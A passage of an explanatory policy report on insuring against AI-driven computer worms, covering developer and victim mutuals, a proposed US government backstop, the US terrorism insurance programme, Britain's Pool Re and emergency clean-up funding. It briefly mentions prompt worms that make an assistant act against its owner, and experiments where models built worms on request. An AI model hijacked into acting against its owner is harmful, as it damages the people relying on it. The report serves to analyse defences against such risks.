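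Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading AI developers form a mutual to insure one another against catastrophes. Each member would have a reason to check the others, because it would share the cost of their mistakes. The mutual could also pay for safety research that no company wants to fund alone. Afroze's proposed scheme for AI agents is inspired by the shipowners' clubs.

A developers' mutual would have few members to share the losses. If five companies each agreed to pay up to $2 billion after a disaster, they could cover a worm that caused $10 billion in losses, but only a tenth of the losses from one that caused $100 billion. Trout and colleagues do not expect ordinary insurers and reinsurers to supply most of the money. They also see limits to catastrophe bonds, which provide only about 0.5 percent of the cover in the cyber market.

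The pool would influence only its members. A developer that earns nothing from the models it gives away could decline to join, and would then contribute nothing. Even if the pool persuaded its members to keep their weights private, attackers could build a worm using a non-member's model. Victims of that worm would get nothing from the pool unless its rules covered non-members' models, in which case members would be paying for risks they could not control.

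A mutual insurer formed by potential victims would be better suited to covering worms. Hospitals or power companies could agree on patching deadlines, inspect one another's networks and warn each other as soon as one of them found an infection. Each member would benefit from the others' precautions no matter who made the model. But the members run similar systems, so a worm could hit many of them at once, and they would need reinsurance or a state guarantee.

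### A government backstop

CSIS proposes that the US Congress prepare a backstop for catastrophic AI losses, with layers modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurance would cover about the first $500 million, an industry pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. CSIS wants better data on AI incidents first, because Congress cannot set the terms sensibly without it.

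The plan's main strength is that insurers and AI companies would lose their own money before taxpayers did, so they would still have a reason to prevent disasters. Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think fears about insuring AI are exaggerated. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing.

As drafted, however, the plan might not cover a worm. CSIS wants the law to define which "foundation model failure" triggers payment. In the Toronto and Palisade experiments, the models did what their users asked, so a worm built the same way would involve no model failure. A prompt worm, which makes an assistant act against its owner, would fit that term better. Congress could solve this by basing the trigger on the damage instead.

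CSIS also proposes that governments license independent organisations to check companies' AI systems, so that insurers know what they are covering. The idea comes from Fathom, the nonprofit that funded the CSIS study. Such checks could show whether a company's AI agents are vulnerable to prompt worms. They would not cover AI-driven worms, because the makers would never submit them for approval.

#### Where the United States and Britain stand

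The US terrorism programme already covers some cyberattacks, but only if the Treasury Secretary certifies them as terrorism. The attack must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States, and aim to coerce the population or influence the government. A worm that a criminal released for money or a hobbyist released as an experiment would not qualify. If nobody knew who had released the worm, the Secretary would still have to judge its purpose. The programme expires at the end of 2027. A bill to extend it for seven years would require the Treasury to announce within 30 days of an attack that it had begun the certification process, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*.

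In June 2022 the Treasury began studying a separate cyber backstop with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In November 2023 it reached a "tentative conclusion" that any scheme would focus on catastrophic risk (Claims Journal, *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2023). The Federal Insurance Office (2024) told an advisory committee that the two agencies had moved on in 2024 to what form a scheme might take. *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository* (Livesay, 2025) reports that RAND, a research organisation, found enough justification to explore federal support.

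By June 2026 there was still no programme. The Federal Insurance Office was "continuing to monitor" the market. Some of the companies and groups that sent it comments wanted a separate scheme for cyber disasters that are not terrorism, while others thought it too early. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the Treasury to ask Congress for a stand-alone programme to reinsure the cyber risks that insurers already cover.

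In Britain, insurers and the government created Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings drove reinsurers out of the market. Since 2018 it has also covered physical damage from cyberterrorism, but this cover would exclude most worms that only wipe data. Britain had no general cyber backstop in September 2025, when an attack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover. The government agreed to guarantee a loan of up to £1.5 billion to the carmaker.

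#### What a cyber backstop would pay

A scheme like FDD's would suit a worm better than the terrorism programme, because it need not depend on the attacker's motive. It would also work if the model was free to download. Suppose the United States applied the terrorism programme's percentages to cyber insurance alone, and a worm caused $100 billion of damage in the country, of which $20 billion was insured. Insurers earned $5.7 billion in 2025 from the cyber policies that the terrorism programme can cover. They would first pay 20 percent of that, or $1.1 billion, and then a fifth of the remaining $18.9 billion. In total, insurers would pay about $4.9 billion and the government about $15.1 billion.

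Victims would still bear the other $80 billion, because this kind of backstop reimburses insurers only for losses they covered. It could still help victims indirectly. Insurers that knew the most they could lose might sell higher limits and remove some exclusions, so more of a worm's damage would be insured.

### Paying for damage while a worm is spreading

A state can compensate victims of any worm, whoever made it and wherever the model came from, but compensation does not remove copies of the worm. In the earlier example of a worm that doubles every three days, infections grow about a thousandfold in a month. A scheme that only pays claims would therefore face a larger bill each week until somebody stopped the spread.

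Trout and colleagues argue that the state already acts as an insurer of last resort, since it will probably rescue essential industries anyway. If it agrees before an outbreak to pay, it can set conditions, such as security standards or a fee. The US government has made a modest profit from the nuclear scheme. For worms, the most useful conditions would require operators of insured networks to patch promptly, maintain internal barriers, test backups and report infections quickly. Conditions on developers would help only with models they had not yet released.

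Money can also slow an outbreak if it arrives quickly enough. To stop the illustrative worm, defenders have to find and clean each infected machine within 4.3 days on average. An insurer can help by sending a response team on the first day, but not if it spends months investigating whether a foreign state was responsible. American nuclear insurers keep staff ready to give people immediate financial help after an accident. A cyber scheme could likewise pay for emergency clean-up immediately and settle arguments over lost profits later. It would have to pay for clean-up at uninsured firms too, since their infected machines can also spread the worm.
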